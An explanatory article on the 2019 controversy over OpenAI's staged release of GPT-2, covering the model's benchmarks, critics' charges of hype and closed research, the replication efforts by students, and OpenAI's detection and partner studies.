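# Yannic Kilcher's criticism of OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2

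## What OpenAI announced and withheld in February 2019

Yannic Kilcher, whom the online AI magazine The Gradient describes as a "YouTuber and AI researcher", makes videos that explain machine-learning papers. He is one of the critics of how OpenAI handled its language model GPT-2 in 2019, who objected that the talk of danger was hype and that holding back the full model was a step toward closed research. His 27-minute video on GPT-2 covers both the model and the controversy, according to Let's Play Index's *GPT-2* page.

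OpenAI was then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Elon Musk and other investors had founded it in 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) safely and for everyone's benefit. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The program could continue almost any passage of English. OpenAI withheld the full version and promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it updated the post and introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a model in steps from small to large. It published the full version in November.

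### Next-word prediction, weights and perplexity

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and can therefore write text. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, starts with a toy version, a table of word pairs from one sentence of scientific prose. In that sentence, "the" occurs five times and is followed by "laws" twice, so the table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the". To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, then uses that word to pick the next, and so on. Mitchell gets "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve" this way, a plausible title that isn't in the original sentence.

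GPT-2 does the same job with a neural network instead of a table, and it uses up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text, while the toy uses one word. A neural network is a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, the program receives a passage with the last word hidden, such as "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble", and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the real word more probable. After millions of such passages, the weights contain everything the model has learned about language. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it with further training, but without them they would first have to repeat the original training from random numbers.

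Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It depends on the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th word given the words before it. A model's perplexity is 2 if it gives every correct word a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in a hundred. The latter is roughly the uncertainty of choosing blindly among 100 equally likely words.

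### GPT-2 and its test results

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, describes four models of the same design, the Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The paper uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. The team collected training text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

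Researchers at the time usually trained a system on examples of the task they would test it on. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 no such examples, and it still achieved the best results to date on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity of 42.16 was about twice the record of 21.8. The team thought this was probably because the dataset's sentences had been shuffled, which destroys the long-range structure of the text.

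The gain was most striking on LAMBADA, a test in which the program must supply the last word of a passage. Human readers need at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.63, so the typical probability for the correct word rose from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9. OpenAI put human perplexity on the test at roughly 1 to 2.

Accuracy, the share of passages where the top-ranked word was correct, improved much less, from 59.23% to 63.24%, against more than 95% for people. The two scores are not fully comparable, because GPT-2 scored 52.66% until the team added a filter to rule out very common words, which rarely end a passage, while the earlier record came from a system that could choose only among words already in the passage. Perplexity can fall a long way without a matching rise in correct answers because it heavily penalises a model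 that gives the right word almost no chance.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | Weights on 14 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 35.13 | 45.99% | 37.50 | published |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% | 26.37 | withheld |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% | 22.05 | withheld |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 8.63 | 63.24% | 17.48 | withheld |
| Best earlier result | 99.8 | 59.23% | 18.3 | |

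Even the smallest model beat the old perplexity record on LAMBADA by a wide margin, but only the largest beat the record on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Scores on both tests improved with every increase in model size, while the method stayed the same. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, granted that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. He still thought the result was worth publishing because it showed what existing methods could do at a larger scale.

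The training text came from the open web, so it might have included some of the test material. Radford and colleagues searched for shared eight-word sequences and found an average overlap of 3.2%, less than the 5.9% that the test sets shared with their own training sets. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7, so memorisation does not explain the result.

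GPT-2 did poorly on more practical tasks. Its news summaries barely outscored three random sentences from the same article. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The team called its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" in practical applications.

OpenAI was concerned about the fluency of GPT-2's text, which these scores hardly measure. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a long news story with an invented biologist and invented quotations. OpenAI had selected its samples by hand, and this one reportedly took ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in the training data and did worse on technical ones. The model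 also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

On 14 February OpenAI released the paper, the 117-million-parameter model and the sampling code, which generates text from a set of weights. It withheld the dataset, the training code, and the weights of the full model and the two middle-sized models.

Outsiders could therefore download and test the small model, but they had to take the full model's score of 8.63 on trust. They could also try to rebuild the full model from the paper, which gave the number and width of the layers, the size of the vocabulary and the recipe for collecting the training text. Beyond that, they mostly needed labour and money. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later cited a public estimate of about $50,000 for the original training. Clark (2024) looked back on the episode in issue 375 of his newsletter,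 *Import AI*.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People were already doing all of these by hand. OpenAI argued that programs like GPT-2, together with similar advances in synthetic images, audio and video, would make fake content cheaper to produce. It also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

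The announcement gave little evidence for the misuses it warned about. The closest thing to a demonstration was a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon reviews to write a review matching a chosen star rating. Clark conceded in 2024 that the team had not run enough experiments to support each warning, and had run none to support the one about impersonation. The worry about false information was easier to illustrate. Later in 2019, Mitchell gave a mid-sized version the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it produced a fluent passage of further falsehoods with links to two real but irrelevant medical papers. She needed several runs to get the passage, and it contradicted itself, but she wrote that she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated.

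OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, to give the field time for discussion. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole.

OpenAI described both the decision and its public discussion of it as an experiment, saying "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Its larger purpose was to get AI researchers to discuss publication norms, a field's shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. It noted that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication. OpenAI's statements also supported the view that the decision was a first step toward publishing less. It quoted its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2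 might be an early case of concerns that could grow.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who co-wrote the announcement, still defended the caution in reply to an OpenAI post that he regarded as revisionist history. According to Fortune (2025), he denied that the caution had rested on outdated assumptions about artificial general intelligence. The 2019 announcement supports him, at least in its stated reasons, because all four misuses it lists are ordinary kinds of deception and abuse.

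### The phrase "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The stronger phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from headlines and does not appear in the announcement. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in The Independent on 15 February, attributed the phrase to OpenAI, though none of the OpenAI sentences quoted in the article goes that far. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* ended "That's Too Dangerous to Release". Mitchell, who saw the phrase in another headline, called it overwrought.

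According to the technology news site The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so the stories all appeared together on 14 February. Half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half concerned the ethics of releasing such models in general, and the coverage mixed the two topics. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators as a class.

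OpenAI emphasized the risks deliberately. In an interview on the day of the release for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark compared OpenAI to the maker of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil. Clark said that most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, but that OpenAI more or less had, hoping that reporters who thought the risks of AI were under-covered would start a better discussion.

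OpenAI's position was that it did not know whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and wanted to try out a procedure while the stakes were low. This matters for the charge of hype because showing that GPT-2 was fairly harmless would refute the claim that it was "too dangerous to release", but not OpenAI's actual position. A critic of that position has to argue that the evidence did not justify the publicity, or that the drawbacks of the caution outweighed its benefits.

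### Why withholding the weights was unusual

Clark said the standard process at the time was to publish the paper, then the code, then the model. Gizmodo also reported that OpenAI was departing from its normal practice of full release. Mitchell said this custom existed because academic publishing requires enough information for others to replicate a result and build on it, and nobody could verify OpenAI's findings without the weights and data. A company selling a product would not owe such disclosure, but OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, in an academic-style paper, under a name that suggested openness.

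Brundage pointed out in the same interview that other researchers had withheld results, models or code before. He thought OpenAI was new in explicitly giving possible misuse as its reason, and in saying so publicly to provoke a debate. He added that OpenAI was trying to make this an explicit norm at AI laboratories.

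## Kilcher's video and the February 2019 argument over hype and openness

Kilcher published his GPT-2 video on 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The date comes from a table of his channel's videos, available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. He called the video "GPT-2: Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", after OpenAI's technical paper. Over the next two days he posted videos on two papers about other subjects. Researchers were already arguing about GPT-2 on Twitter, Reddit and their own blogs when the GPT-2 video came out.

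The video's description offers a look at the model "and the surrounding controversy", followed by a link to OpenAI's post and the paper's abstract. Most of the 13 tags are technical terms, but they also include "security" and "controversy". No transcript was available to show what Kilcher argued, and the description doesn't indicate which side he took. His later remarks on OpenAI are much better documented. The arguments below come from other people in the dispute and aren't evidence of his reasoning at the time.

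The video's reach was modest. Let's Play Index showed 24,943 views by October 2025, when the channel had 301,000 subscribers. Those views built up over more than six years, so the audience during the dispute was presumably much smaller. There is no evidence that the video influenced OpenAI.

### Four claims that critics ran together

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, described the mood among academics the day after the announcement. As Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, told it, the reaction among academics who work on language was largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and didn't deserve media coverage, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Other critics added that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that its secrecy would spread. That makes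 four claims:

- GPT-2 was no great advance.
- OpenAI overstated the danger.
- OpenAI withheld the model to get publicity.
- Withholding it set a precedent for closed research.

Many critics made several of these claims at once, but each needs its own evidence. Overstating a danger doesn't prove that a laboratory wanted publicity, because people can overestimate risks in good faith. A laboratory can also seek publicity for a real danger.

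### How much of an advance GPT-2 was

Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher in Stanford's language-processing group, raised the most specific technical doubts in his Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He thought GPT-2 wrote better than any other program he had seen, but he was less sure that it was a better model overall than public models such as Google's BERT. BERT learns from the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before. Google's researchers had run experiments separating the benefit of using both sides from the benefit of size, but OpenAI had published nothing similar. OpenAI also hadn't trained GPT-2 further on particular tasks, so nobody could compare it directly with competing models on summarization or translation.

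Both sides agreed that the method was old. Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, said GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of what the same team had published months before. But he thought the academics were wrong to conclude that it didn't matter. In his view, showing that something can be done at all is usually the hard part of developing a technology. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, but the wider community paid attention only when OpenAI showed what such a model could do.

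Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, had worked on neural networks that hold conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he recalled searching his own system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that fitted the conversation. After that experience, GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. He would have been moderately impressed if the program had merely remembered the invented biologist's name to the end. In response to the suspicion that GPT-2 was reusing memorised templates, he cited OpenAI's finding that the model's samples overlapped less with its training text than human-written text from the test set did.

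Eric Zelikman's reply to Zhang in The Gradient relied on test scores. Not every newer design would have matched GPT-2's large gain on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. The Universal Transformer, a recent variant, had a perplexity of 136 on that test, worse than the 2016 record of 99.8. GPT-2's gain on Wikipedia articles was much smaller, and the previous record-holder, Transformer-XL, had at most 151 million parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-2. Still, Transformer-XL, unlike GPT-2, had been trained specifically on those articles.

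Zelikman also compared the writing with a sample from a story generator that Facebook presented in 2018. The Facebook text was shorter and more repetitive, and it did not make clear whether the scientists in the story had found a virus, a chemical or a monster.

The claim that GPT-2 was no great advance is therefore right about its method but wrong about its results. Zhang's request for a controlled comparison was reasonable, but it mostly concerns how well GPT-2 handled tasks such as summarization. OpenAI was worried about how well GPT-2 wrote, and even Zhang ranked it first in writing.

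### Whether OpenAI overstated the danger

Zhang's main argument would apply even to a much better text generator. He divided technologies that people can misuse into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as deepfakes and Photoshop. He argued that governments have to restrict the destructive kind, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from the fallout, but that deception works much less well on people who know it is possible.

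Zhang compared machine-written text to altered photographs. Stalin had his enemies erased from historical pictures when few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let everyone do this, including high-school students, and Zhang thought society had come through fairly unharmed because everybody knows about Photoshop. He expected people to become similarly sceptical of machine-written text.

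He also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI had hand-picked both the unicorn story and its prompt, and a nonsensical prompt makes a nonsensical continuation look appropriate. Even so, the story contradicts itself within a few lines. The animals seem to have one distinctive horn and then have four, and the discovery is news in the prompt but almost two centuries old in the story. Zhang judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

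Zhang corrected part of this criticism after Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a note saying that the raw samples were in fact much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones. Lowe was more satisfied with OpenAI's reporting because it had published hundreds of raw samples and stated how many attempts each featured sample took. He still wanted to know how many prompts the team had tried before choosing the ones it displayed.

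Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mocked OpenAI's concern. In a tweet that The Next Web reprinted, he pointed out that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. His serious point was that people already do everything OpenAI feared. Lowe answered that automation makes it cheaper. Governments already recruit thousands of people to write slanted comments. A good text generator would let groups with less money run similar campaigns and let governments run larger ones. The volume of comments matters because people are strongly influenced by how many others seem to share a view.

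Zelikman worried most about this kind of faked grassroots support, known as astroturfing. He cited the fake public comments supporting the US communications regulator's decision to drop net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Those comments were easy to spot because nearly all followed the same format. A program like GPT-2 could word each one differently, and the inconsistencies that Zhang found in a long story hardly matter in a two-sentence comment.

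Zelikman also rejected the comparison with Photoshop. He argued that pictures usually support something a person has said or written, while language is how people tell each other almost everything, so becoming suspicious of all text from strangers would do much more harm than becoming suspicious of pictures. He disliked all the ways of adapting that he considered. Verifying every user would end anonymity, and relying only on trusted contacts would create echo chambers. Longer posts would be harder to fake, but only until the models improved.

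Howard asked how much protection OpenAI was actually buying. He estimated the cost of rebuilding the model as follows:

1. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, had taken a month to train on eight GPUs, the processors used for this work. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so it would need about 80 GPUs for a month.
2. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or around $5,300 a month. Ten of them would cost about $50,000.
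3. Trial and error might double the bill to $100,000. Someone with more patience could buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for around $20,000, and train for ten months.

Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford to train its own version, so he estimated that withholding the weights would delay a serious attacker by at least a couple of months. He still saw value in the delay because, in computer security, a person who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. He didn't want to make zero-days, which are attacks that come without such warning, acceptable in AI. But he also thought the best defence against machine-made disinformation was for many people to have the same tools, and withholding the model kept those tools from anyone who couldn't pay to train their own. He was sure that somebody would misuse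 the technology, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

Nobody in this exchange had evidence of real misuse of GPT-2, so both sides were forecasting. Zhang's examples are good evidence against the fear of convincing long news stories, but weak evidence against the fear of mass-produced comments. His practical position was fairly similar to Zelikman's. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wanted to give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract. He would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would use the time.

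### Whether the withholding was a publicity stunt

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was among the best-known people to make this accusation. VentureBeat listed him among those who called the release an irresponsible, fear-mongering PR tactic and a publicity stunt, though the wording is VentureBeat's paraphrase.

Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, pointed out that journalists had seen the results early in the press briefing, under the embargo, while he knew of no outside researcher who had seen the large model. In a tweet that The Next Web also reprinted, he concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

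The Next Web itself considered the embargo normal practice. It blamed OpenAI for sending a mixed message in its email, and journalists for their headlines. It concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". It expected the damage to last, because far more people would see the alarming headlines than read the sober articles that followed.

Lowe explained that the supposed stunt would work because news outlets give more space to AI research when they can present it as dangerous, and withholding a model makes that story easy to write. The coverage would then make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. Lowe granted that OpenAI had a reason to want attention, which probably brought the non-profit donations, and that it had let journalists use GPT-2 to get coverage.

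However, a laboratory that was sincerely worried and wanted people to listen might have done the same things. Lowe concluded that outsiders couldn't know OpenAI's main motive and had to take its word. He found it fairly easy to trust OpenAI because he had interned there in 2017 and knew some of the people involved, though this also makes him less neutral than most critics as well as better informed. He thought some of the hostility came from the word "Open" in its name and from its link to Elon Musk, who to his knowledge had already left the board.

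Howard offered some evidence that OpenAI's concern was sincere. Its researchers had written a lot about the social effects of AI, and someone heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision had led the writing of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on the subject. The report recommended that researchers let possible misuse influence their norms, and that they adopt practices from fields such as computer security. Howard complained that he had yet to find an argument for releasing the model that addressed what these researchers had said. The earlier work shows that OpenAI's staff were worried about misuse before GPT-2's launch, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 justified the worry.

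OpenAI certainly wanted coverage, or it would not have briefed journalists and let them use the model. The evidence from February 2019 does not show whether it would have withheld the weights if no journalist had been interested. Some people thought the attention was useful. Zelikman argued that a flat refusal to release had more emotional force than a promise to wait for better laws, and that legislation needed the hype. Zhang's remedy for deceptive technology was to make its power as widely known as possible, which also takes publicity. A critic who accepts Zhang's Photoshop argument can object to misleading headlines, but cannot very easily object to the amount of coverage.

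### Whether it would make AI research more closed

Zhang also worried about OpenAI's influence on other laboratories. He believed that its history of publishing code and models had inspired them to do the same, and that they might now follow its example in withholding them.

Zhang thought a great deal would be lost if others followed OpenAI's example. Public code let researchers build on each other's work within moments, without recreating it first. Artists had used it to make a portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars, and projects like that showed the technology to people who would never read a research blog. Published code and models also let outsiders check extraordinary results. Zhang didn't doubt OpenAI's results, but he said it had earned that trust through its earlier open work, and less honest laboratories could use the same secrecy to hide false claims.

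The week after the announcement, OpenAI's representatives faced some of their critics in a live-streamed panel, which the TWIML podcast later published as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, worried that the field was moving away from openness because it suddenly felt threatened. According to VentureBeat, she said OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics in marginalized communities, who had the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious copying. She thought the paper and other public material made the model easy to reproduce.

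Howard's estimate that reproducing the model would cost $100,000 resolves most of the apparent inconsistency between saying that criminals could easily reproduce it and saying that academics could not. A government that wants to influence an election can easily afford that amount, but most students cannot.

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, replying for OpenAI, said they weren't highly confident the model would do more good than harm. They also said OpenAI had considered giving access to vetted researchers or industry partners. That would have let some outsiders check the results, but OpenAI would still have chosen them.

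Other defenders saw a different precedent in the decision. Zelikman agreed with OpenAI that a case with limited consequences was the right one to practise on. Lowe pointed out that some companies already had teams that reviewed research before release, and that nobody outside knew their standards. OpenAI seemed to him the only industrial laboratory considering these questions in public, but he thought its invitation to send comments by email was inadequate. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for researchers to go through before publishing, similar to the existing one for reproducibility.

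The fear of a precedent applies even if OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was sincere and sensible, because other laboratories could still cite safety when they had commercial reasons for keeping a model private. In February 2019 this was a prediction that only the later behaviour of OpenAI and its competitors could test.

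## What the staged release showed by November 2019

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. In the meantime, it released three smaller versions and let outside researchers study the larger ones, while students in Germany and the United States tried to build their own copies. These months produced the first real evidence on two of the critics' complaints, that OpenAI had overstated the danger and that withholding the weights protected nobody.

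### The four releases

Kilcher's 18 February video came more than two months before OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May. He was therefore responding to the original plan, which did not promise any further release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | the paper and the sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | sample texts from all four models and a basic detection method |
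| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | a first technical report and a model agreement for sharing weights |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | a stronger detector |

The first three figures are slightly higher than those OpenAI gave in February (117, 345 and 762 million), but the models are the same. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the last release the same day.

The pauses were meant to give people time to study each model, discuss its effects on society and see the effects of its release. OpenAI would watch how people used a smaller version before publishing a larger one. It also shared the two largest models privately with research partners. It published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling method so that people working on detection could study the full model's writing without its weights.

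In May OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and noted that many groups could train something similar themselves. The critics' point about easy replication was therefore one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing more. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind.

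### What OpenAI and its partners found

By August OpenAI had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output. OpenAI's main account of the project is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. OpenAI published it in August and revised it in November.

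Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some, so the result reflects a person working with GPT-2 and is weak evidence of how often the program writes a convincing article by itself. Hugh Zhang had objected in February that OpenAI hand-picked its samples, but someone running a disinformation campaign could do the same.

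The Cornell team then asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. That gain also suggests that withholding the full model for the last eleven weeks, when the 774-million version was already public, achieved little, at least if credibility is a good measure of danger. But the danger also depends on how many attempts a model needs to produce a usable text, since needing fewer makes it easier to misuse.

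The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This was better evidence than the Amazon-review demonstration in February. The team's work showed that an extremist group could adapt the model, but not that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

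OpenAI built its detector by training an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. It caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a website receives a million comments, of which 10,000 come from a machine, and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind:

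- It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written comments.
- It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human-written ones.
- About five in six of the comments it flags are therefore by people.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch 9,990 machine-written comments and wrongly flag only 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that its detector wasn't good enough to use alone and that websites would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and further training of the language model made detection harder still. But detectors became more reliable when trained on larger models' output, which gave OpenAI a defensive reason to publish the full version. Publishing the detector also let people practise evading it.

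### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy wrote that he had never used a Transformer before and had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. Google provided the expensive part, the computing power, for free. He trained the model for about a week on hardware he described as more powerful than OpenAI's.

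The model was much worse than he had thought. He had let test material get into the training data and had used measures he didn't fully understand. After OpenAI helped him check the results, his model's perplexity on the LAMBADA test was 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. Even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, had done better, at 35.13.

Having the paper and enough hardware was therefore not sufficient. Leahy had to guess at settings that the paper left out and collect his own training text. He also had to use a different procedure for adjusting the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. Withholding the training code and data did hinder him, though perhaps not by much, since he thought the faults were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, a researcher who had led a similar project, said Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data.

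Leahy decided not to publish, for reasons that had little to do with the model's quality. Shevlane reconstructed the decision from interviews in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. Jack Clark of OpenAI told Leahy about Russian disinformation campaigns, which made him take the possible harm more seriously, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of far more capable AI, told him that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, which was largely the critics' view of GPT-2 too. The researcher's concern was that laboratories should get used to being cautious before they built something dangerous, and this argument changed Leahy's mind at once.

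On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Shevlane describes these perplexities as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than those of the 774-million model.

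The Brown team put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Jeremy Howard's basic estimate in February. That figure covered one successful run, but Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing to train ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person who did not experiment could train one for under $10,000.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, many other people could too. They also thought that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them hindered the people trying to detect it. After 22 August, anyone could download the students' model, which was close to the one OpenAI was still withholding, so OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public. This doesn't show that the earlier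 withholding achieved nothing. The students had built on the code for Grover, a program for generating and detecting fake news that Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published in late May, so someone starting in February would have had a harder job.

The cost barrier was bound to fall anyway. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that he had spent about three hours and $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. He calculated that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

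### Why staged release depended on other laboratories

Withholding a model delays its spread only if everyone else who can build it also withholds it. Shevlane argues that AI research is poorly organised for this. One major conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of what a rival needs is already published. Researchers also advance their careers by publishing on popular subjects, and GPT-2 had become one.

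Several groups cooperated anyway. Hugging Face, then a start-up making conversational AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Companies could enforce such decisions because they reviewed papers before publication and employed policy and public-relations staff who worried about the consequences.

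In September, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose output was easier to steer than GPT-2's. The Grover team had initially given its largest model only to researchers who asked by email, but released it to everyone the same month on the grounds that similar models were already public. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, and estimates that a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months.

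Google's cloud business supplied free computing to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team, though this had little to do with the dispute over safety. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show that large models were easiest to train on its own chips. He said Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about the company handing out dangerous computing power.

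OpenAI also gave people reasons to build copies. Zellers told Shevlane that his group had asked for access to GPT-2 and was offered terms too restrictive for its research, which was one reason it built Grover. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2. Leahy said that the mystique around the model made rebuilding it more attractive. The warnings that persuaded companies to hold back therefore also worked against OpenAI's policy by making GPT-2 an exciting target for a student. Giving more researchers access might have removed one motive for replication, but each additional copy could have leaked.

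Outside opinion in August was similarly divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that the staged release was not much use because GPT-2 was too easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the idea of gradual release but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare".

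### Two explanations for the lack of observed misuse

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Programmers were using GPT-2 to complete code, and others used it to help with grammar.

A critic could reasonably take the scarcity of misuse as a sign that the danger had been small all along. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such programs wrote more reliably, which is close to Zhang's argument in February that GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. But a defender could answer that there was little misuse because OpenAI had held back the best version.

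The timing makes it hard to choose between them. OpenAI reported its finding on the day it published the full model, before it could observe how the public would use that version. The 774-million-parameter model and the Brown students' copy had both been available for eleven weeks, but a group planning a campaign might well need longer than that to adapt a model and use it.

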